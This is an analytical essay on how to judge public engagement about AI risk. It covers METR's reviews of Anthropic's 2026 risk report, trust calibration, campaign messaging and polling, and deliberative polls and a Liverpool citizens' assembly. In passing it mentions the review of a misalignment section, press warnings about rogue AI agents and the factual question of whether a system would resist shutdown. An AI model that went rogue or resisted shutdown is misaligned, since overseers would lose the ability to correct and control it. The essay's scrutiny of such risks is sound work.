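In August 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a report on the risks of its systems. One section covered the danger that AI would speed up AI research until people lost control of it. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Press coverage repeated this, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), which reported that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

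The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about that point. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, read a private version of the August report and saw other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the private and public versions of the report. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought that figure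 more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement may have been true, but it conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had. A careful reader of METR's review should have kept trusting the claim of low risk but trusted the claim about speed less. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its policy, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

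In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the case depended mainly on a survey of 16 of the company's staff. METR (2026) found that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anyone who trusted the February claim reached the right conclusion, but Anthropic had not given them good enough reason to believe it.

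An outside check also moves the problem of trust to the checker. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the estimate.

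METR gave the public some help in deciding whether to trust it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's disclosures. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

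The terms of such a review matter as much as the reviewer's character. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a reader who sees only the reviews a company has allowed cannot know whether it blocked others.

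### Does dialogue raise trust in its sponsors?

Research gives sponsors only conditional grounds to expect that public engagement will build trust. Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford, in *Democracy in Practice* (2002), scored 239 American cases of public participation in environmental decisions against five goals, including trust in institutions. Participation tended to do better across these goals when the agency in charge responded to what people said and the discussion was good. However, the cases came from published accounts, and agencies were not randomly assigned to listen, so those that listened well may have been more trustworthy from the start. In Britain, many participants in GM Nation? suspected that the government sponsoring it had already made up its mind.

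In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the American psychologist Paul Slovic asked students to imagine 45 news items about a nuclear power plant near their homes and rate how much each would change their trust in its management. Bad news lowered trust far more than good news raised it. The good news with the largest effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to shut the plant. Students' guesses about imaginary news are weak evidence of how a real community would react, but they suggest that sponsors gain more trust by giving up some control, which a dialogue evening does not do, than by explaining themselves.

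The sponsor may also have cause and effect reversed. In *Trust in Risk Regulation* (2005), Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon used a British survey to test whether trust in regulators made people accept GM food or whether people's opinion of GM food shaped their trust. The results fitted the second account better. If the same holds for AI, people who dislike the technology will mistrust whoever regulates it, and a dialogue designed to raise trust in the regulator will do little to change their minds about the technology.

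Even a successful dialogue reaches few people. Sixty citizens may leave a panel with a higher opinion of the ministry that convened it, but the rest of the country has at most read about the panel.

### Measuring whether trust follows the evidence

O'Neill's distinction suggests a better test, which is whether people's trust in a claim is calibrated, rising when they see good evidence for it and falling when they see that the evidence is poor. An evaluator would choose several safety claims that outsiders have already checked, some well supported and some not, and ask people how much they trust each one before and after an event.

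Suppose two events produce the following average scores on a ten-point scale:

| | Trust in a well-supported claim | Trust in a poorly supported claim | Change in average trust | Final gap between the claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 | +2 | 0 |
| Event B | 5 to 7 | 5 to 3 | 0 | 4 |

A sponsor who wanted to increase trust would prefer event A, where the audience learned only to believe the company more. Event B did not raise its audience's average trust in companies, but it taught them to tell good claims from bad ones.

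The METR reviews would make good material, because METR found one of Anthropic's conclusions sound and the evidence for another inadequate. The evaluator would also need to include a bad criticism of a good claim, or a cynic who marks down every criticised claim would score well. As with the quizzes, both sides would have to accept the answers, but nobody disputes that a missing survey answer differs from a negative one.

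Researchers have used parts of this method. *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, defines calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Experimenters in that field vary a system's reliability and observe whether people rely on it more or less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, applied a similar idea to public information. In five experiments, one on the BBC News website, the researchers gave some people figures on subjects such as unemployment with a numerical range and others the figures alone. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Anthropic could probably have said "roughly two" with little harm to its reputation. But unemployment figures are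 far less frightening than runaway AI research, so the result may not fully apply.

### The need for some trust beforehand

Defenders of trust as a goal can reply that evidence doesn't persuade people who trust nobody. A person who thinks METR is a front for the industry, or for its enemies, will learn nothing from its reviews. The problem is worse in an emergency. If a government institute warned that a newly released model could help amateurs make a pathogen, officials could not wait for the public to weigh redacted evidence. People would act on the warning only if they already trusted the institute.

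This reply is right, but it justifies much less than the original goal. It calls for people to trust the bodies that issue warnings enough to listen to them, and gives no reason to raise trust in the companies those bodies check. An evaluator could measure trust in a warning body by asking people whether they would follow a warning from a particular institute, and whether they would still follow it if the company concerned denied the danger.

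People who give warnings can overreach too. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study and saw only the published evidence. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold and that a naive extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year. Someone could reasonably trust METR's estimate of a doubling, which its evaluators said might be nearer a factor of 1.3 or 3, and still give much less weight to the extrapolation.

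## Success as public pressure for regulation

People can understand a warning, and trust whoever gives it, without doing anything about it. Campaigners therefore judge engagement by the pressure it puts on politicians to regulate. Public pressure matters on this view because a few companies decide how fast to build the most advanced AI systems, and they can afford lobbyists. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that some company leaders now want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but President Trump resists it because he fears China would gain an advantage. Campaigners hope voters can change his mind, or at least Congress's.

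Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala of the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that studies how to mobilise people over AI, set out the most detailed version of this view in November 2025. They wrote with colleagues at the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) and the campaign agency Blue State. They want governments to guard against catastrophe, but advise campaigners to talk mostly about jobs and children.

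### The argument from salience

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think are important, as distinct from how worried they are when asked about it. A pollster who asks about AI brings the subject to mind, but voters get no such prompt on election day, and one who fears AI may still choose a candidate because of the price of food.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that politicians follow the public on issues that voters rank highly, and that lobbyists and officials decide the rest. AI ranks low, so the industry will usually get its way unless campaigners make AI matter more to voters. They point to new political committees in the United States that raise money to elect opponents of AI regulation. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan,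 and similarly found that managers tended to win when voters were not paying attention.

California is a partial exception. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Few Californians were probably voting on the issue, but a determined legislator and some expert advocates were enough to get the law passed. It was much milder than a bill Newsom had vetoed a year earlier after heavy lobbying by companies, so the salience argument may explain why advocates had to settle for less.

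### The survey and the message test

In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet 57 percent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 percent on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that people care about AI mainly as part of other problems, and recommend that campaigners appeal to them through those problems.

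They also sorted the respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions, and looked for groups that were both worried about AI and likely to act. They recommend two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are mostly white-collar workers who use AI heavily and fear for their jobs, while "World Guardians" are older, more affluent people who sign petitions and worry about society as a whole. They estimate that the two groups total about 51 million people in the five countries. Unlike a citizens' assembly, a campaign doesn't have to mirror the population and can succeed with a minority that votes and writes letters.

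The message test followed in October 2025. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes (children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction), and tested them on 1,063 Americans from online panels. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. A message that people picked as most compelling about as often as least compelling scored around zero.

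Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also scored well, and their scores varied the least. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

The team wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative, but it measured which messages people preferred to others. The results rank the 18 messages against each other but don't show whether any of them would lead people to act, and nobody in the study had to sign or send anything. The focus groups also give a reason to doubt that the preference for messages about jobs would turn into action. People who cared deeply about their jobs rarely connected the threat to politics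 and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction. A single message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero, and one clumsy message could have done the same to existential risk. The similar results across demographic groups don't rule this out, because every group saw the same messages. An attack with an AI-designed weapon would also be a catastrophe, so the test is stronger evidence against talking about extinction than against talking about catastrophic AI risk in general.

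Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect AI campaigns. One of their examples fits the first mechanism poorly. Worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old Californian had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. People did not avoid this story, although it was about death. The third mechanism explains the reaction better, since any parent can imagine losing a child.

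A better test would randomly assign each person one message, give everyone a working link to contact their representative, and count how many use it. Repeating the count some months later would show campaigners whether the people they persuaded to act were still active.

### The case for stating the extinction risk plainly

Some of the best-known campaigners reject the indirect approach. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". People who believed this, he wrote, were "past the point of playing political chess about a six-month moratorium". In a 2025 essay, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares urged people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", because listeners take a concern less seriously when the speaker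 seems ashamed of it.

The dispute over messages is partly about which law to ask for. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Fear of unemployment might justify retraining or a tax on automation, and fear for children might justify age limits on chatbots, but neither comes close to justifying a treaty that bans a kind of research. Trippenbach and colleagues want safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which make sense even to someone who has never thought about extinction. They can start with jobs, whereas a campaigner who thinks only a halt would work has to explain why weaker measures would fail.

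There is some evidence that legislators respond to plain speaking. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, tells them directly that AI could cause human extinction, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. But backing a statement is much easier for a politician than voting against her party. The group also won this support in private meetings, without first making AI a leading issue for voters.

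Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign in their experiments that extinction messages distract readers from the harms AI does today. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, these results leave open whether extinction narratives affect regulators and funders. Regulators have limited staff, so officials who work on runaway AI are unavailable to work on biased hiring software. Present harms could also distract from catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign about children could stall at parental controls and content warnings, which would calm the public without making a catastrophe less likely.

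### Recruiting people on one worry to win policy on another

Their strategy relies on what they call spillover, in which laws passed because of everyday harms also protect against catastrophe. This raises the question of whether it is honest for a campaign to recruit people over one worry to win policy on another.

Those who think it is acceptable for a campaign to draw on support from people with other worries can point out that nobody has to lose by it. A mother who signs a petition for independent testing of chatbots gets that testing, even if the same law also makes it harder to release a model that could help someone build a pathogen. Political coalitions have always included people with different reasons for joining. Trippenbach and colleagues draw a comparison with the environmental movement, which brought together people concerned about air quality, wildlife and energy security. The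 worries about jobs and children are also reasonable, and campaigners may well share them.

Those who object can reply that the mother has lent her name for her own reasons, and that a campaign hiding its main reason is using her. Suppose 10,000 parents sign a petition against companion chatbots, and the organisers present the signatures to Congress as support for halting the training of new models. Many of those parents might oppose a halt. Hiding the main reason is also risky, because an opponent who discovers it can call the concern for children a pretext. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, objects to concealment more generally. It argues that people who privately fear extinction and publicly ask for something milder mislead everyone else about how serious the problem is.

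In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok asks whether people could defend a practice openly to those it affects. A campaign for chatbot testing would pass this test if its leaflets mentioned that the organisers also fear losing control of AI, and would fail if it would collapse when its supporters found out. Trippenbach and his co-authors published their strategy, but for other campaigners rather than for parents. The permissive answer is therefore right only when the law the campaign seeks follows from the worry it appeals to, and its supporters could easily find out the organisers' other reasons.

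Whether signatories understand a campaign's demands matters for measurement as well as ethics. An evaluator can ask a sample of them to name the main demand. If most can't, the signature count overstates the pressure for it.

### Concern and salience in 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that extinction warnings had produced no sustained mobilisation and that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk. Three American polls from 2026 provide a check on this. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,200 adults in late September. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument around the start of June. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 1,119 adults in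 October. Sanders and Catalini's *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cover different questions from that poll.

| Measure | What people answered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll |
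| Belief | 27% of voters think human extinction because of AI is likely | Jain |
| Policy preference | 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slow development | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Salience | 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues | Jain |
| Salience | 35% name AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy | EconoTimes |
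| Salience | About 40% of voters want new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, compared with about 80% for the cost of living | Sanders and Catalini |

A campaigner could accurately quote the first row, and a sceptic the fourth. The gap between concern and belief comes partly from the wording. Someone can be very concerned about the possibility of a terrible outcome while thinking it unlikely, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

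The Seismic team was right about salience. A quarter of the voters in Jain's poll thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, and only about 2 percent thought it likely and did rank AI as one. So among the 6 percent who put AI in their top two issues, only about a third expected extinction, not much more than in the electorate as a whole. Rounding makes that fraction very rough, but it suggests that many of the voters who care most about AI have other reasons, such as jobs. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worries that only a crisis would change AI's salience. Public pressure that began only after a crisis would be late for any danger, and it would be no help if the crisis were extinction.

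Concern that AI will end humanity has become more politically divided. YouGov (2023) found that 43 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share among liberals then rose from 42 percent to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share among conservatives went from 45 percent to 44 percent. A general rise in unease does not fully explain this, since Pew Research Center found that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026, after rising from 38 percent in 2022. Concern that grows mainly among liberals may win over one party but could make it harder to pass a law that needs votes from both.

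Other polls partly support the finding that people worry more about concrete dangers. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from March 2026, reports that 41 percent worried that some technology would end the human race, while 79 percent worried about technology's effects on children's development. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more concerned about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about autonomous AI doing so (33 percent). But in an earlier AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted in September, about eight in ten said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as important, roughly as many as said so about protecting workers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), which summarises that poll, reports this agreement in both parties. Rating each goal separately lets people call everything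 important, which is why the Seismic team made its respondents choose. Even so, the result suggests that the public takes losing control of AI more seriously than the message test implied.

Local opposition to data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, is the clearest case of a concrete worry becoming political. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent opposed one in their community, and according to EconoTimes, Gallup found that 30 percent of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. This is good evidence for starting with things people can see, but poor evidence for spillover, because a company can build elsewhere if a town turns it away, and the town has no reason to care how the company tests its models.

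The polls also don't show what caused these opinions. Quinnipiac interviewed people soon after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, and after company leaders themselves had asked for a slowdown, so campaigners may have had little to do with the rise in fear.

### Signatures and bills

Signatures are the easiest form of action to count. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In October 2025, the institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public supported building it. The call mentioned extinction and gathered more than 100,000 signatures within months. A plain warning can therefore attract growing numbers of supporters, but signing takes only a minute, and the signatories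 came from many countries whose governments do not regulate American companies.

Bills show that some politicians are paying attention. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed federal testing of advanced AI systems for dangers that included loss of control. A month later they proposed banning AI companions for minors. They addressed the abstract danger and the concrete one in separate bills, which does not fit the idea of spillover. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which according to *Reason* magazine would also pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by early December. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), published on 16 September, quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes"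 until mandatory safeguards were in place.

Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills every session and pass a few in every hundred. A bill can reflect public pressure, one senator's convictions or a wish for publicity. Co-sponsors from the other party, committee votes and amendments that companies lobbied against are harder to get and would be better measures of public pressure. The demand for a halt goes beyond what most of the public supports. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

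### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a drama on the American network ABC about a nuclear attack on the area around Kansas City. No AI campaign has reached nearly as many people. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the film as one that changed both opinion and policy. They think it avoided the problems of extinction messages because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War.

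Studies of the film at the time found much less change. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans by telephone before and after the broadcast, and reported in *Before and After The Day After* (1986) that opinions on nuclear policy had hardly moved. *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television* (1985), by Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, found that the film had subtler effects, such as making nuclear war more salient to viewers, but did not dramatically shift what people wanted the government to do.

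One reason may be that the film had few people left to convince, since large majorities already favoured a freeze on nuclear weapons. Another may be that it didn't point to one policy. Supporters of a freeze could take it as proof that the weapons had to be eliminated. Defenders of deterrence, some of whom appeared on ABC right after it aired, could take it as proof that the country had to be strong enough to prevent an attack. A year later President Reagan, who opposed a freeze, won 49 states against an opponent who supported one. Campaigners on AI face the same problem, because a frightened voter might want a halt, or might want her country to build the technology before China does.

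Reagan had watched the film at Camp David before the broadcast. He wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and concluded that the country had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. In 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles. Some people credit the film with a part in this, but Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival as Soviet leader probably mattered much more.

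## Success as good deliberation

Advocates of deliberation want members of the public to hear the evidence on each side and then argue the question themselves, rather than watch others argue, as viewers did when ABC followed *The Day After* with famous guests debating deterrence. By this standard, the exercise succeeds if the process is fair and well informed, whether the participants ask for a halt to AI development or for faster progress. A petition, in contrast, is judged by how much support it wins for its demand.

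The theory behind this is deliberative democracy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it holds that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind it, not merely from adding up preferences. An ordinary poll adds up the preferences of people who may never have thought about the question before. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that advocates of deliberation admit most people will usually not study an issue in depth. They organise it to find out what the public would think if it did.

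This view suits a disputed danger because nobody can yet mark the public's answers right or wrong. But a fair process has more authority over some questions than others. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls compared fair gambling with a criminal trial. When people bet freely at fair odds, any distribution of winnings is fair, because there is no other standard to judge it by. A trial has a separate standard, which is whether the defendant committed the crime, so a careful jury can still convict an innocent person. Policy on catastrophic AI risk involves both kinds of question. A fair process may settle as well as anything can how much danger a society should accept in return for new medicines, since that is largely a matter of values. But whether a particular system would resist a shutdown is a matter of fact, and a well-run assembly could get it wrong.

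Some advocates also value what deliberation does for participants. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, argue that assemblies exercise seven civic capacities, including self-reflection, reasoning and dialogue, which weaken without use. An evaluator who accepts this would want to know whether participants still reason better a year later, which a survey at the end of the assembly can't measure.

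### Nine criteria for a good process

The quality of an engagement exercise's output is hard to determine, so Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer, in *Public Participation Methods* (2000), proposed that evaluators decide which features of the process are desirable and measure those. Of the nine they listed, five are acceptance criteria, which affect whether the wider public will accept the exercise, and four are process criteria, which affect whether it runs effectively. The last column of the table gives examples of how an exercise on AI could fail each criterion.

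| Criterion | Type | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Acceptance | Participants broadly mirror the affected public | Only people already interested in AI come |
| Independence | Acceptance | The organisers run the exercise without bias | An AI company picks all the speakers |
| Early involvement | Acceptance | The public takes part as soon as value judgements matter | A company asks about safeguards after it has decided to release the model |
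| Influence | Acceptance | The output has a genuine effect on policy | Officials file the recommendations and do nothing |
| Transparency | Acceptance | Outsiders can see how the exercise works and reaches decisions | The organisers keep the briefing secret |
| Resource accessibility | Process | Participants have the information, experts and time they need | The sponsor withholds its test results |
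| Task definition | Process | Everyone knows the nature and scope of the task | Participants don't know whether they may recommend a ban |
| Structured decision-making | Process | The exercise has a suitable way to reach its conclusions and show how it did so | The chair writes up the conclusions alone |
| Cost-effectiveness | Process | The exercise is worth its cost | A long assembly answers a question that a survey could have settled |

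Rowe and Frewer's criteria include influence as well as process, so an assembly that every official ignored would fail one criterion however well it ran. The criteria have no weights, so an evaluator who simply counted passes could give eight out of nine to an exercise whose organisers had rigged the evidence.

A bigger gap is that none of the nine assesses how well people reason. A representative group with plenty of time, good documents and a clear task could still spend four days repeating first impressions. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (2003), by Marco Steenbergen and colleagues, presents a Discourse Quality Index that scores each speech on such things as whether the speaker gives reasons, appeals to the common good and treats opposing arguments with respect. They first applied it to a parliamentary debate, but an evaluator could also use it on transcripts of an assembly's table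 discussions, provided somebody recorded them.

### How a Deliberative Poll works

The most standardised method of deliberation is the Deliberative Poll, which surveys a random sample of people before and after they receive a balanced briefing and take part in moderated discussion. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, began developing it in the late 1980s to improve on ordinary polling, and ran the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026).

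1. The organisers recruit a random sample of the population.
2. The participants answer a survey on a set of policy proposals before they learn anything more about them.
3. They receive a briefing that gives arguments for and against each proposal. Advisers with different views check it for balance. In a 2023 forum on chatbots sponsored by Meta, the briefing covered 38 proposals, as described by Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*.
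4. The organisers randomly divide the participants into small groups, and a moderator keeps each group to the agenda and draws out quiet members. In Stanford's online polls, software does the moderating, in video groups of about ten.
5. The groups put questions to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
6. The participants answer the same survey again, individually, without having to reach a consensus.
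7. A control group of similar people, who do not deliberate, answers both surveys too.

The Harvard event with Nate Soares had no control group. Control groups matter because outside events can also change participants' opinions. Suppose support for licensing AI models rises from 50 to 62 percent among participants, while an alarming news story breaks between the two surveys. If support in the control group rises from 51 to 55 percent, the organisers can credit deliberation with about eight points of the rise, not twelve. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three of Stanford's online polls, but one had no control group, so the paper could not compare that poll's opinion changes with those of people who had not deliberated.

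Comparison with a control group measures the effect of the whole process, though, not of any one part. Participants read the briefing, heard the experts and talked to strangers, and any of these could have changed their minds.

### Stanford's polls on AI

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on AI regulation that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held in October 2025. Participants considered the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as hiring, healthcare and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67.

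The lab's online summary does not report how opinions shifted relative to the control groups, and the sample sizes limit what the poll could detect. By a standard calculation, the national participants and their controls would have to differ by about nine percentage points in the second survey before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the Colorado groups by about 18. Comparing each person's answers before and after would lower these thresholds, but a modest shift among 52 Coloradans would still be hard to tell from noise.

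The poll is also out of date, because Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in 2026. According to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the new law drops the duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" and relies on the state's existing discrimination laws. Companies that use the algorithms no longer have to complete a lengthy impact assessment. The participants' considered judgement was about duties that the state dropped within a year, so it would need updating even if the process had been perfect.

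A month after that poll, the lab ran its Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by making a purchase. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were partners, and 503 people in the United States and India deliberated. Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, an announcement by the university centre that houses the lab, reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if users had to approve actions before they became final. They also wanted agents to ask people about their cultural norms rather than guess. Neither this announcement nor Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports how many participants changed their minds or compares participants with a control group.

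Neither reports that a company changed anything. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing "key focus areas". Rob Sherman of Meta said the forum showed how companies and researchers could work together. In its account, updated four months after the forum, Meta lists the findings and says it hopes the format will be a blueprint for others. The lack of reported changes doesn't matter if the only measure of success is the quality of deliberation. But if the forum had led a company to drop a plan to let agents spend money without approval, that company would have had a much more impressive result to report.

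### The Liverpool residents' assembly

A citizens' assembly asks more of its members than a Deliberative Poll does, because they write recommendations together instead of only rating proposals that others drafted. In March 2025 the Civic Data Cooperative, a public data project in the Liverpool City Region, held one over four weekdays to ask residents what "trustworthy and beneficial data and AI innovation" would look like there. Independent evaluators watched the sessions, interviewed participants and surveyed them several times. Beckett and Fryer-Smith (2025), in *Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation*, judged the assembly very successful overall, but their detailed findings are less favorable.

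The Sortition Foundation wrote to 21,000 households and drew the assembly by lottery from those who replied. The 59 participants came close to the targets for gender, age, ethnicity, disability and council area, though they were slightly better educated than planned. Knowledge of AI was harder to balance. Only five people who had never heard of AI replied, and four of them declined to take part. The organisers partly made up for this by including more people who knew little about AI or were unsure about it.

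The evaluators asked participants before and after the assembly to rate the impact AI would have on society, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The table leaves out the six people who answered "don't know" before the assembly. Nobody gave that answer afterwards.

| | 0 to 3 | 4 to 7 | 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, August 2023 | 14% | 58% | 25% |
| Assembly before (36 people) | 3% | 69% | 28% |
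| Assembly after (45 people) | 7% | 31% | 62% |

At the start, enthusiasts were present in about the right proportion, but people with a bleak view of AI were almost absent. One participant gave a score of 3 or lower, while the national figures would suggest five. Demographic quotas could not prevent this, and the organisers had not set a quota based on this question. The national figures were also 19 months old, and opinion may have changed since.

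By the end, most assembly members were positive. Beckett and Fryer-Smith call the group "more polarised" because the middle shrank and both ends grew, though the positive end grew far more. They could follow 28 members from start to finish. Six began with no opinion. Of the other 22, 14 became more positive, five did not change and three became more negative. The assembly had no control group, but little else is likely to have changed so many minds in the same direction within a few weeks.

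The order of the evidence probably made participants more favourable to AI. The first day deliberately presented the opportunities, and its speakers came from the health service, the regional authority and the university, the three organisations that were going to sign the assembly's charter. Their senior staff also sat on the steering group. The second day was meant to balance this, but only half the tables discussed harms, while the rest discussed benefits. The organisers added a session on risks on day three, after many participants had already formed a good opinion of AI. One participant said on the first day that it was "almost like trying to convince us". At least one facilitator encouraged a table to be positive.

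The evaluators found the imbalance by comparing the planned programme with what happened in the room. Participants didn't report it. Of the 52 who rated the information, 50 agreed that it was fair and balanced and none disagreed. People can recognise a speaker who is pushing a view, but they can't notice the absence of an argument they have never heard, so a satisfaction survey is weak evidence of balance.

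Participants were similarly generous in rating how much they had learned. After the fourth day, 35 of the 52 rated their knowledge before the assembly at 1 or 2 out of 5, and nobody rated their knowledge after it that low. Of the 31 people asked in a later survey to explain what AI is, about seven gave a reasonable definition. Another seven answered too vaguely to show understanding, and most of the others described uses of AI and stressed the good ones.

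The assembly's way of reaching its conclusions was also weak. The tables drafted about 80 principles, which the chair merged and cut to 22 during the last lunch break for a vote. Some participants didn't understand how she had done it. The evaluators suspected that people then voted for the principles their own table had written. Even so, only one of the 31 people who answered the final survey was unhappy with the finished charter of 11 principles.

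The evaluators were independent, but they advised the team during the assembly. At their suggestion, the organisers mixed up the tables for the second week, partly because only half the tables had discussed harms in any depth. This improved the assembly but made the evaluation slightly less independent, which seems acceptable for an exercise meant to produce a usable charter.

### Who chooses the question and the experts

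Liverpool is an example of organisers tilting a discussion without meaning to. Critics of deliberation think bias is built into the process, because someone has to set the question and pick the experts before any participant arrives, and the sponsor usually pays that person. Brian Wynne made this complaint about official dialogues on science, and it is stronger when the sponsors make the product under discussion.

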